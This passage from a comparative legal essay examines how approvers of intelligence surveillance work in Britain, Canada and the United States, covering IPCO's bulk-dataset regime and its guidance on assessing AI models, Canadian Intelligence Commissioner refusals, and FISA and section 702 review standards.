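IPCO agreed that use is relevant, but not that training a model necessarily points towards a low expectation of privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, it could point towards a higher one. Forum members may not care if a model learns shipping slang from their posts, but they would probably object if it learned to match nicknames to real people. This matters because the Act lets an agency define a category partly by use. IPCO said a commissioner would have to be satisfied that any category for such work had appropriate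 limits.

The 2016 rules did not cover datasets that an agency searches on another organisation's computers. The 2024 Act brought these under the double lock. IPCO expects difficulties here too, because the agency often knows little about what the other organisation holds, and it may be impossible to audit the searches afterwards. If the agency cannot describe the data in its application, a commissioner's review will be limited, even under a demanding standard.

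### Objections and the government's answers

Privacy International and Liberty had told Anderson that the existing safeguards were inadequate, and Privacy International saw no change in technology since 2016 that justified weakening them. The two groups then joined four others, including Big Brother Watch and the Internet Society, in Open Rights Group's *Joint Briefing on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*. The briefing urged peers to oppose the clauses that created the low/no regime and warned that many of the Bill's powers might breach the right to private life.

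Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, defended the clauses in a Commons committee in March 2024. According to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2024), he said the volume and variety of data had grown exceptionally since 2016, and that the old safeguards made it harder for the agencies to work quickly and develop new capabilities.

This is convincing for some of Anderson's examples of low/no data, such as newspapers and company registers, but less so for another, content from video-sharing platforms. A video may be public because one person posted it, while the neighbours and children in the background had no say. The campaigners' objection is strongest for data like this.

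The House of Lords Constitution Committee wanted to see the code of practice while Parliament was still debating the Bill. The government replied in a letter to the committee's chair, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (Home Office, 2023), that it had published draft excerpts. When the Home Office later consulted on full drafts, Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* complained that they did not limit the regime's ambiguity or its potential for arbitrary use. The Internet Society's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Consultation Response to the Home Office* (2025) still called the low/no concept "unsafe".

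Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can see classified material, accepted that the agencies needed wider powers but wanted more oversight in return. Each agency must send a minister an annual report on the datasets it holds under Part 7A. Lord West, a member of the committee, proposed sending the same report to the committee and to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The government refused, but agreed there was a gap and offered the committee a separate report.

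Sir Julian Lewis, the committee's chairman, told the Commons that this would make more work for the agencies, leave out the Commissioner, and cover only category authorisations. The last point worried him most, and he asked for an assurance that the committee would get everything in the minister's report except details of current operations. He wanted safeguards in the Act itself, because the government could weaken a code of practice without consulting Parliament. The Act as passed requires a report only on categories.

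Leaving out the Commissioner may not matter much, since IPCO's inspectors can examine the agencies' holdings anyway. The other omission is more serious because, if an official puts the shipping forum into an approved category, no judge has to approve that decision and the report to the committee need not mention it. Inspection is then the main independent check on whether the forum belonged there.

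### The AI Proportionality Assessment Aid

Part 7A governs the data an agency keeps but does not set out how a commissioner should assess a model built from it. Anderson had suggested that the law might eventually have to focus less on how agencies get bulk data and more on how they use it, and might have to protect people from biased or badly trained models as well as from loss of privacy.

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) covers some of this ground. The Panel is the group of outside experts that commissioners can consult, and Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, chairs it. In 2023 she had written a framework with Janjeva and Oswald for assessing how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy. They published it through the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The Panel built on that framework, added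 further considerations and arranged its questions by four stages in the life of a model:

- Concept: Why is AI more suitable than software that follows fixed rules? What are the effects of flagging the wrong person, or of missing the right one? Could more intrusion during training mean less once the model is in use?
- Development: Could the agency manage with less data? Does the labelling reveal sensitive facts that the model doesn't need? If an outside company supplied the data or a ready-made model, what assurance is there about where the data came from?
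- Operation: Does the data the model will analyse match the data used to train and test it? Can the agency stop partway to avoid producing results it does not need? Do people have to check the results, and can they keep up?
- Exploitation: Who gets the results, and do they understand the model's limitations? Do the results go straight into another model without anyone looking at them? How do staff report harm that follows from a mistake?

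Intrusion during training shows why it helps to look at all four stages together. If the agency trained its model on real messages from an old smuggling case, it would intrude on the people in that case. But the model might then be accurate enough for analysts to open far fewer innocent messages at the exporters' company. A commissioner who reviews only whether a training dataset is low/no cannot weigh the intrusion during training against the later reduction.

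The Panel says that the aid is not the legal test of proportionality and does not represent IPCO policy. It is meant to help people decide whether a model is the right tool for a task, and its questions have no correct answers. IPCO (2025) adds that the Panel makes no decisions and that its advice cannot constrain a commissioner, so a commissioner could approve a warrant without consulting the aid. But some of the aid's questions overlap with the legal ones. For example, a model that cannot recognise smugglers has no rational connection to catching them, and if a simple search for product codes would find the same people, it may be a less intrusive alternative.

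### What a judge could tell from the papers

No commissioner approves an AI model itself, but one might appear in a warrant application, for instance if the agency explained that it would use software to sort the exporters' messages to protect bystanders' privacy. The minister's papers could include what officials plan to do: who will see the results, whether an analyst will check them before anyone acts, whether they will be fed into another model, and who will deal with mistakes. A judge can spot a gap in such a plan without knowing how the model works.

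Other questions need technical evidence, including whether fixed rules would work as well, whether the agency could use less data, and how often the model is wrong. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees, ten of whom are involved in the illegal exports. According to the application, the model detects nine in ten offenders and wrongly flags only 2% of innocent staff. Even with those error rates, it would flag about 100 innocent people along with nine of the offenders.

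The judge can do this sum only if the papers give both error rates, and also needs to know how those rates were measured. A model tested on tidy business correspondence may do much worse on hurried messages full of slang, or on messages from staff who write in a second language. Finding this out requires someone who can examine the test data.

Human checking falls somewhere in between. The papers may say that an analyst will review every flagged message, and the commissioner can test whether that is realistic by asking how many there will be. If there are 3,000 a day and each takes two minutes, the work would take 100 hours a day, or more than twelve people working full time.

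Commissioners can ask the agency for such figures or consult the Panel. According to IPCO's report on 2024, commissioners sought outside clarification in 93 cases that year, not counting requests for communications data. In most of those cases, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. Commissioners refused 13 applications, including one for a class of bulk personal datasets. IPCO does not say whether any of these cases involved AI.

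Commissioners have less reason to take an agency's claims about its model's error rates on trust when they can have the figures checked. Although the agency's engineers will usually know more about the model than a judge does, an independent expert with the right security clearance can rerun the test, which isn't possible for a claim about an informant's reliability.

### What IPCO looks for in inspections

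IPCO also examines AI after an agency has started using it. In March 2025 it published its "scope of interest" in AI, which mainly covers whether AI increases the number of people that authorities can investigate and how it changes the intrusion on targets and bystanders (IPCO, 2025). UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* reports that IPCO expects AI to have an early and significant impact on intelligence work.

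The scope includes both specially built models and AI features in ordinary office software. It covers tools that analyse intercepted material, manage its deletion or help officials apply for warrants. The warrant tools deserve particular attention from commissioners, who rely on applicants to disclose the weaknesses in their own case. Software that turns an analyst's hesitant notes into a confident application could remove doubts that a commissioner needs to see.

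Inspectors now use the scope to ask authorities how they use AI. Members of the Panel joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ and several police bodies in 2024, so some of the people inspecting the systems understand the technology. IPCO has also begun to explore AI tools for its own work, but says it will not let them make its decisions.

IPCO has published little about what the inspectors found. The technology chapter of its report on 2024 describes the new approach but gives no findings on AI. IPCO promises an update in the report on 2025, but in August 2026 its *Annual Reports* page still listed the report on 2024 as the newest. Its *Technology Advisory Panel* page showed no further paper on AI in July 2026.

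The Home Office cut IPCO's budget by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million, and IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. This would matter most for datasets in approved categories, because an inspector may be the first independent person to look at them.

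## Canada: reviewing whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable

A British minister does not have to explain in writing why a warrant is proportionate, which is why Joanna Cherry asked how anyone could review the decision. A Canadian minister has to give reasons, which are reviewed by the approver, the Intelligence Commissioner, whose office dates from 2019. The commissioner decides whether it was reasonable for the minister to conclude that an activity is proportionate, not whether it actually is. Although this sounds more deferential than the British test, the commissioner has several times refused activities because the minister had not justified them, even though the minister might have been able to.

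### What the commissioner approves

Under Canada's *Intelligence Commissioner Act* (2019), the commissioner must be a retired judge of a superior court. The government appoints the commissioner part-time for a term of up to five years, renewable once. Simon Noël has held the job since October 2022.

He reviews permissions for two agencies. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects foreign intelligence from the internet and telephone networks, and protects important computer systems from hackers. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats to the country's security, partly through undercover officers and informants. The main permissions that need his approval are for:

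- foreign intelligence work by CSE that might break a Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy
- CSE's cybersecurity work on government systems, and on outside systems that matter to the government, such as a telephone company's
- the classes of datasets about Canadians that CSIS may collect, and each foreign dataset it wants to keep
- the classes of otherwise illegal acts that CSIS officers and informants may commit under cover.

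These permissions are much broader than a British interception warrant. CSE may not direct its activities at anyone in Canada, so if the sanctions-busting exporters were a Canadian company, Noël would not review their case. If they were in Dubai, CSE could probably read their messages under a year-long authorisation covering a whole method of collection, and Noël might never learn of them.

The commissioner normally has 30 days to decide and must give written reasons for both approvals and refusals. Noël told a parliamentary committee that his decisions are binding, according to openparliament.ca. If an agency wants to proceed after a refusal, it must return to the minister with a better case.

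The Act lets the commissioner attach conditions only when CSIS wants to keep a foreign dataset. While Parliament was considering the bill, Jean-Pierre Plouffe, who later became the first commissioner, proposed letting the commissioner approve any authorisation subject to a condition that the minister accepted, according to openparliament.ca.

However, commissioners have read the Act as allowing them to approve part of a foreign intelligence authorisation and refuse the rest. This makes it easier to refuse, because a commissioner who had to accept or reject the whole document might hesitate to block a year of intelligence collection over one bad paragraph.

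### How Vavilov changes the question

The Act requires the commissioner to review whether the minister's conclusions "are reasonable" but does not define the word. Commissioners use the test that Canadian courts apply to other official decisions, which the Supreme Court of Canada restated in *Vavilov* in 2019. That case concerned an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies.

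Noël explains the reasonableness test in the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner Decision and Reasons* (4 April 2024). A reviewer starts with the decision-maker's reasons and tries to understand them. The reasons must be justified, transparent and intelligible, and the decision must fit the relevant facts and law.

Under *Vavilov*, unlike *Wednesbury*, a minister's decision can fail review because the reasons contradict each other or leave out something important, even if many reasonable people would accept the result. This is nearly the reverse of *Miss Behavin'*, where a lawful result made up for poor reasoning.

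For a foreign intelligence authorisation, the minister must conclude that there are reasonable grounds to believe that the activity is reasonable and proportionate, and the commissioner then reviews whether that conclusion is reasonable. With so many layers of reasonableness, few activities would fail if the commissioner looked only at the outcome. But Noël takes "proportionate" to require a balancing of interests, so he looks for evidence that the minister weighed them. He describes himself as a "gatekeeper" who must carefully examine whether the minister gave Canadians' privacy proper weight.

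Suppose an approver applying this test received the exporters' file. If the minister had written only that the warrant was proportionate, the approver should refuse the warrant. If the minister had written that secondary data would take three weeks to analyse and that the next shipment would leave in ten days, and the file supported both claims, the approver would have to approve it, even if they would have decided differently.

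### The research data that CSE could not explain

In March 2024 the Minister of National Defence renewed one of CSE's foreign intelligence authorisations and added a class of supporting activities. His only example was acquiring a certain kind of data for research, to help CSE develop new tools. Noël refused the new class and approved the rest of the authorisation.

The public version of his decision does not reveal what the data was. It might have included information about Canadians, which CSE may keep only if it is "essential" to international affairs, defence or security. CSE normally treats information as essential if the agency needs it to understand or provide foreign intelligence.

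The minister wrote that CSE would delete any information about Canadians that was not essential. But he also stressed that the data had to be complete to be useful, which suggested that CSE would delete nothing. According to another passage, CSE would apply privacy measures before sharing the data outside the agency, which implied that it would not apply them to data it used itself. Noël could not tell what CSE intended to do, and concluded that the minister had not shown that he knew either.

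Even if CSE planned to keep everything, Noël could not see how the data would pass the test. CSE was acquiring it to develop tools, not for its intelligence value, so it was unclear why CSE would need any of it to understand foreign intelligence. And if CSE planned to delete what was not essential, nobody had explained how it would find the Canadians in what could be a vast quantity of data. CSE had promised to update its policy, but gave the minister neither a draft nor a date.

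Lux Ex Umbra's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025), a post on a blog that follows CSE closely, guesses that the data was metadata, the records of who connected to what and when. CSE had used metadata for research before. In 2012 it used two weeks of records about devices that had connected to the Wi-Fi at Toronto's Pearson airport to work out how to tell what kind of place an unknown internet address belonged to. It chose a Canadian airport because it could check its results against public information. If the 2024 data was similar, deleting Canadians' records would have ruined it. An agency that wanted to train an AI model on a complete set of messages would have the same problem.

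Noël also found that the minister had not analysed proportionality. The authorisation would have let CSE acquire data made up entirely of highly private information about Canadians. The minister had not considered whether CSE could use data that included fewer Canadians, or none. This question is close to the one about secondary data in the exporters' case, but Noël did not answer it himself. He said that acquiring even a large volume of very private information for research might be proportionate if the minister explained why.

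Noël's last objection was that the class was too broad. It allowed "any other activity" reasonably necessary to support the authorised ones, a phrase repeated from the law that governs CSE, and the one example given did not limit it. He had already rejected two versions of this clause in 2023. The earlier one covered any activity that helped with another valid authorisation. The later one copied the phrase from the law and added that CSE would notify the minister if it did something not described in the rest of the authorisation. Lux Ex Umbra (2024) explains that the law requires the minister to judge what is reasonable, and that a minister cannot delegate that judgement to CSE by approving in advance whatever CSE later thinks is reasonable.

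The minister did not ask for the refused class when he renewed the authorisation in 2025. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026) suggests that the supporting activities reappeared that year in a different authorisation, which Noël approved in full. Some of the papers still suggested that CSE might use these activities to support work under other authorisations, but Noël was satisfied that the wording of the authorisation itself did not allow this. The blog raises the possibility, explicitly as a guess, that the new activities involved analysing metadata with AI.

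### Crimes that an informant may commit

The only refusal in 2025 concerned CSIS. An informant in an extremist group may have to break the law to keep the group's trust, and Canadian law allows this if the act belongs to a class that the minister and the commissioner have approved. The law never allows some acts, including causing bodily harm, obstructing justice, detaining someone, and damaging property in a way that endangers a person.

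In 2025, the Minister of Public Safety asked Noël to approve nine classes. Noël approved the eight that he or his predecessor had approved before and refused the new one. The public version does not reveal which crimes the new class covered. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026), the minister had repeated the list of forbidden acts without applying it to the crimes in the class or considering how those crimes might affect institutions such as universities, the press and Parliament.

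Repeating the list does little to help the people who have to follow it. Suppose an extremist group tells an informant to prove his loyalty by setting fire to a rival's shed, which is next to a house. Damage to property may be allowed, but not if it endangers someone. The informant's handler needs to know before the fire whether the class covers arson in this situation. If the minister hasn't thought about arson, the handler will have to decide alone, probably in a hurry.

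CSIS's informants may not infringe rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In the same file, a memorandum from the minister's department suggested that this rule might still permit infringements that a court would consider justified. The minister's conclusions did not mention the idea. Noël approved the eight older classes only on the understanding that they permitted no infringement at all. The Act gives him no power to attach conditions to this kind of authorisation, but his understanding has much the same effect.

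Noël sometimes excuses a missing explanation. The minister had not explained why he could list some offences that were not yet in force, so Noël worked out the explanation himself: the offences were clearly defined, they would probably come into force, and leaving them out would create a gap. He seems to insist on an explanation when Canadians' rights depend on it, and to be more relaxed about technical points. That is sensible, but it leaves the commissioner a good deal of discretion over when a missing reason matters.

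By the end of 2025, Noël had not ruled on a second attempt at the new class. But he did say that if CSIS wants to change its interpretation of the Charter rule, it must put a detailed case to the minister, who must address it in his conclusions.

### How often commissioners refuse

The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner publishes the result of every case:

| Year | Approved in full | Approved in part | Approved with conditions | Refused |
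|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 58 decisions, about one in six, gave the agency less than it had asked for. This rate is not very comparable to the far lower refusal rate of British commissioners, because a British refusal stops a single warrant, while a Canadian partial approval usually removes one paragraph from a document that covers a year's work. Four of the eight partial approvals involved some version of CSE's "any other activity" clause, so the Canadian rate partly reflects a long disagreement over that clause.

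Noël also has far more time for each case than a British commissioner does. He issued only 14 decisions in 2025, while a British commissioner who decides seven applications a day makes that many in two days. The April 2024 decision runs to 26 pages.

The only outright refusal, in February 2023, concerned classes of datasets about Canadians. Because of that decision, CSIS amended a separate request to keep a foreign dataset in March, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner. In June, in another *Intelligence Commissioner Decision and Reasons* (2023), Noël approved a class of Canadian datasets.

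These classes resemble the categories of low-privacy datasets that British agencies can now have approved, but CSIS must also get the Federal Court's permission to keep each Canadian dataset.

In August 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years, but its application left out information about an incident in which it had kept information about Canadians for too long. Noël allowed it one year, in his only conditional approval (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, 2025). CSIS supplied the missing information when it applied again, and he approved the new request in October 2025. The shorter term gave CSIS a strong incentive to be open, and Noël did not have to choose between ignoring the omission and making CSIS delete the data.

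### What an agency can do without approval

A refusal has less effect if the agency decides that it never needed approval. In 2022 Plouffe rejected part of CSE's authorisation for protecting government networks because that part was outside the scope of the law, but CSE went ahead anyway. According to Lux Ex Umbra, the dispute was about publicly available information in which Canadians might still have a reasonable expectation of privacy. CSE apparently thought it could collect such information without an authorisation if the risk to privacy was small and it removed anything private.

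Noël disagreed but could not stop CSE, because he has power only over activities a minister submits to him. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which checks the agencies' work afterwards, largely agreed with him. Both thought Parliament should amend the law, and CSE agreed that an amendment would make it clearer. Until Parliament acts, CSE's lawyers strongly influence which activities reach the commissioner.

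Noël has found a similar gap in Bill C-8, which deals with cybersecurity in industries such as telecommunications. He believes CSE could receive private information under the bill without independent approval, and has proposed an annual authorisation to cover this. The House of Commons did not adopt his proposal, and he repeated it to a Senate committee in May 2026.

The minister must give the commissioner everything he had before him, including confidential legal advice, except Cabinet confidences. If a minister relied on a secret Cabinet paper about the importance of a foreign target, Noël has to judge the conclusion without seeing that paper. He has asked for access to Cabinet confidences, even in redacted form, and says that without it he cannot fully assess whether a conclusion is reasonable. This is a serious weakness, because his review depends on reading the minister's reasons.

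### The case for written reasons

In Britain, Forsyth and Lord Carlile treated the minister's accountability to Parliament as a reason for judges to hold back, but Noël treats it as a reason to demand more of the minister. He argues that a minister can be accountable for letting an agency break the law only if the minister understands what the agency will do, and that the minister's conclusions have to show this understanding. That seems right, because if a minister signs something without understanding it, an approver who defers to the minister is deferring to the officials who wrote the application.

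Written reasons also make some mistakes visible. The contradiction about deleting Canadians' data emerged from comparing the minister's conclusions with CSE's application, and might never have been noticed if he had only signed the authorisation. Written reasons also give the commissioner something to check the following year. Noël adds remarks to his decisions about matters that worry him but do not justify a refusal (33 in 2025), and then checks whether the agency has responded. After earlier remarks, CSE now tells the minister that it "will" pick up information about Canadians by accident, rather than that it "may".

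The minister and CSE can ignore Noël's remarks more easily than his refusals. In 2023 he pointed out that the minister, who wants the intelligence, also has to decide when CSE may use private communications between lawyers and their clients. A year later he had seen no sign that the minister or CSE had considered the problem.

Noël wanted to know whether CSE would keep information about Canadians and why it needed to. A defence minister with a department to run should be able to explain that in a page, without mastering the details of CSE's research data. The burden is also small because there are only about a dozen authorisations a year. It would be much heavier for a British Home Secretary, who decides several warrants every day, and officials there would probably start copying the same paragraphs from one warrant to the next.

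The opposite criticism, that the standard is too weak, is harder to answer. The commissioner must approve a decision that he thinks is wrong if good reasons support it. In a 2025 case, CSIS wanted to keep a foreign dataset that it had rarely searched in five years. Noël observed that this undermined the claim that the dataset was likely to be useful, but he accepted CSIS's explanation and approved the request. An approver who decided the matter afresh might have told CSIS to delete the dataset.

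Agencies may also learn to write better reasons without changing what they do. CSE's repeated attempts at the "any other activity" clause look a little like this, since each version addressed Noël's last objection but kept the clause almost as broad. The best protection is an approver who reads the whole file and compares it with the reasons, as Noël did in April 2024. That works only if the file is accurate and complete, which the public cannot check because the published decisions omit most details of the activities.

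The redactions also make it hard to tell how Noël would review an AI system, or whether he already has. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which receives a copy of every decision he makes, may reveal more. CJME, a Canadian news outlet, reports that the review agency is studying how the country's security agencies define, use and oversee AI, which they have already used to translate documents and detect malware.

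## The United States: one surveillance judge, two standards

Canada's commissioner reviews all of the minister's conclusions for reasonableness, but American judges who approve spying inside the United States apply different tests to different parts of the same application. They decide for themselves whether there is enough evidence against the target. If the target is an American, they must accept a senior official's certification of why the government needs the surveillance unless it is clearly wrong.

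These rules come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Applications go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which now has eleven federal judges, who normally hear only the government's side. The House of Representatives had wanted ordinary federal courts to hear applications, and the Senate a special court. According to the conference report published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, they compromised on a court of seven judges from different parts of the country.

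### One application, finding by finding

FISA would not cover the British exporters unless they were working for a foreign power. So suppose the company is American, and the FBI believes its sales manager, a US citizen, is illegally shipping missile parts on the orders of a foreign intelligence service. The FBI wants to monitor his work email, his phone and a computer at his home.

The U.S. Code section *Issuance of order* lists the findings the judge must make. A judge who makes all of them "shall enter an ex parte order as requested or as modified". "Ex parte" means that the order is made without hearing from the target.

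The judge first confirms that a federal officer made the application and that the Attorney General approved it, which requires little more than checking the signatures.

The judge must also find, on the facts submitted, "probable cause to believe" that the manager is "a foreign power or an agent of a foreign power". Probable cause means a solid reason to believe something, well short of proof. The judge decides this question afresh, without deferring to the Attorney General's opinion.

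The House committee that considered the bill in 1978 expected judges to be satisfied on every element. In this case, the judge must be satisfied that the people giving the orders work for a foreign power and that the manager is acting for them in the kind of secret activity the Act covers. The committee also expected judges to consider how reliable an informant was, how the informant knew, and how old the information was. An American judge who thinks the informant is passing on gossip can refuse the application, which Matthew Ryder feared a British commissioner could not do.

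The judge cannot find that an American is a foreign agent solely because of activities the First Amendment protects, such as speech. If the FBI's only evidence is that the manager gives talks praising the foreign government, the application fails.

The judge must also find probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, "each of the facilities or places" the FBI wants to monitor. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, told a conference that judges ask, for example, how the agency knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer. If the FBI cannot answer this about the manager's home computer, the judge can approve monitoring of the email and phone but not the computer.

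The minimisation procedures limit what the agency collects, keeps and shares about Americans. The manager's colleagues will write to him about their holidays and divorces, and the procedures should stop the FBI from keeping these details. The judge decides whether the procedures meet the Act's definition and can change them if they do not.

The judge applies a different standard to the certification. The National Security Adviser or another designated senior official must certify that the information sought is foreign intelligence and that obtaining it is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* also requires the official to certify that "such information cannot reasonably be obtained by normal investigative techniques", and to explain why.

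If the target is a "United States person", which includes citizens and permanent residents, the judge must find that the certifications "are not clearly erroneous". American appeal courts apply the same standard to a trial judge's findings of fact. They can overturn a finding only if they are firmly convinced that it is wrong, not merely because they disagree with it. If the manager were a foreigner on a temporary visa, the judge would check only that the certification was complete.

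Suppose the judge would narrowly have preferred to start with the manager's call records and the company's shipping documents, much as the judge in the British exporters' case preferred secondary data. The certification covers whether less intrusive methods would work, so the judge has to accept the official's answer. The judge can demand more information before deciding, but cannot refuse because a doubt remains after the official has answered.

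The judge also makes no finding about whether the surveillance strikes a fair balance. A judge who thinks it intrudes too much for what it is likely to achieve can shorten the order or tighten the minimisation procedures, but must approve the application in some form if it passes every test on the list.

### Why Congress divided the decision

The House committee wanted a senior official to study each case and explain in writing why the government needed the surveillance. It hoped this would discourage officials from signing standard paragraphs and stop them from naming a foreign power as the target when they really wanted information about an individual.

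It did not want judges to replace that official's judgment with their own. For Americans, it thought the clear-error test would give judges a workable way to review a certification and possibly reject it, though it acknowledged this was not comparable to a finding of probable cause. For foreigners, it relied on two other protections. A judge would still have to find probable cause, and a named official would be accountable in writing for the decision.

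Some critics thought judges should have no veto, because foreign policy decisions belong to politicians who answer to the people they put at risk. Lord Hoffmann gave a similar reason for deference in *Rehman*. The committee responded that judges should defer on only part of the application.

This is a good reason to defer on whether information would be useful. An official who knows what the government has already learned about a foreign missile programme can tell better than a judge whether the manager's emails would add anything. It is a weaker reason to defer on whether normal investigative techniques would be enough, since judges who handle criminal cases know a good deal about what police can learn from records and interviews. The committee said this part of the certification was particularly important when the target was an American, which makes the light review harder to understand.

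Congress has since changed both halves of the application. Until 2001, the official had to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Congress then changed the wording to "a significant purpose", which is easier to certify and harder for a judge to call clearly wrong.

In 2024, Congress strengthened the judge's position by requiring the FBI to swear to its facts and disclose information that might clear the target. If the target is an American, the FBI must also summarise the investigative techniques it has already used. The judge can compare that summary with the official's certification that normal methods would fail, and can ask what the certification is based on if the FBI hasn't tried any.

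### Section 702: judging the rules without seeing the targets

Congress added section 702 to FISA in 2008. It let agencies target foreigners abroad, with the help of American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification to the court, which could approve surveillance under it for up to a year (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

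The court checked only whether the certification contained everything the law required. It did not review, even for clear error, whether the officials were right about the intelligence they needed. But it decided for itself whether the procedures for choosing targets, minimising information about Americans and searching the collected data complied with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

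A certification on drug trafficking shows the difference. Congress had added information about the international drug trade to the Act's definition of foreign intelligence, and the court approved the certification in April 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The judges had to decide whether the rules for spying on traffickers gave Americans enough protection, but not whether such spying was a sensible use of the power.

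The court seems to have taken this part of its work seriously. In 2024, it acted on three section 702 certifications and modified the orders for all of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The court must now also appoint an outside lawyer to help it with these certifications, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. It made no such finding in 2024. British commissioners have no equivalent requirement.

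The weakness is that the judges never considered the individual targets. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 in 2025, whereas individual FISA orders for electronic surveillance covered fewer than 1,000 people. If the sales manager's buyer is a foreigner in Dubai, an analyst could target him under the approved procedures and collect the manager's emails to him. The FBI could then search the collection for the manager's name without a warrant, so it might read some of the emails it wanted without any judge having found probable cause against either man.

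Members of Congress have argued for years about whether to require a warrant for such searches. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025, more than in 2024 but far below the 119,383 searches it counted in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but surveillance under it continues. The law lets existing approvals remain valid until they expire, and the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027.

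Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target once the approval expires. The court received 257 proposed applications for individual surveillance and searches in 2025, so it could not examine hundreds of thousands of targets in the same way. Most of the surveillance would have to stop or move to other legal powers.

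### How often the judges say no

The government and the court count the same work very differently. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified eight, or about 3%.

The government must normally send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. Judges can raise objections at that stage, and the government often changes its request before filing the final version. The court's own figures include these changes, along with applications that the government abandons after learning that a judge would not approve them.

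The table gives the court's figures for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Share modified or denied | 26% | 39% |

The argument over these numbers goes back at least to 2013, when critics called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of applications. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in a letter to two senators that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September that year underwent substantive changes after the court intervened. Lawfare, a legal website, noted that this figure did not include corrected typing errors. Boasberg later said that judges modified or pared back about one in five requests.

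Walton's letter also gave the critics new material by disclosing that the court's legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. KBIA (2013), an American public radio station, observed that people could accuse the court of working "hand in glove" with those lawyers. Court staff who help to repair an application may find it harder to see that it should be rejected, a risk that British commissioners' early briefings also carry.

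The figures are good evidence that judges don't sign whatever they receive, but weaker evidence of how much surveillance the judges prevent. The court counts an order as modified even if a judge only shortens it or adds a reporting requirement, so the 39% includes some minor changes. The figure also leaves out some important changes, because the court does not count cases where the government answers a judge's doubts by adding facts to the application, unless the order changes too.

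The published figures do not show which finding led a judge to object, or whether a judge has ever rejected a certification as clearly wrong. The courts' administrative office gives examples of modifications, such as changing the description of a target or an account, tightening the minimisation procedures and shortening the surveillance. These mostly concern matters that judges decide for themselves. If judges almost never reject a certification as clearly wrong, the clear-error test may matter mainly because officials know that a judge will read what they write.

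### Whether to split the standard

Splitting the standard removes some of the uncertainty about deference in the British test. An American judge knows from the statute to give no special weight to the FBI's view of the evidence and a great deal of weight to the certification.

A single standard also fits some questions badly. A lenient one is likely to let through officials' mistakes about the evidence, while a strict one requires judges to form their own view of which foreign secrets the country needs, which Forsyth thought they should not do.

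But the benefit depends on which questions the judge decides. David Anderson's 2015 proposal for Britain also split the decision, but the minister's certificate would have covered only the needs of defence and foreign policy. The American certification also covers whether a less intrusive method would work, and the agency has an obvious interest in the answer. The FBI may well prefer reading a suspect's email to spending months on shipping records, even when the records would be enough.

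Dividing a decision into separate findings can also mean that no one considers it as a whole. Suppose the evidence against the sales manager barely amounts to probable cause, his children also use the home computer, and his emails would probably add little to what the government knows. The application could still pass every test, but a judge who had to assess proportionality could refuse it because weak evidence and a small benefit do not justify reading a family's messages.

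A better split would leave officials to judge how valuable the intelligence is, subject to review for clear error, and have the judge decide everything else, including whether the evidence is sufficient, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the surveillance is proportionate overall. Officials would still have a lot of influence, as the Home Secretary did in *U3*, because a high estimate of the intelligence's value makes almost any intrusion look proportionate. The judge would therefore need a written explanation of that estimate and the power, which FISA already gives judges, to demand more information when the explanation is inadequate.

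## The Netherlands and New Zealand: approvers who decide for themselves

American surveillance judges weigh the evidence against a target themselves, but mostly have to accept an official's word that no milder method would work. Approvers in the Netherlands and New Zealand also decide whether a milder method would work and whether the intrusion is proportionate. If giving approvers this much power paralysed operations or made refusals common, the effects should be visible in these two countries.

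### How the Dutch board decides

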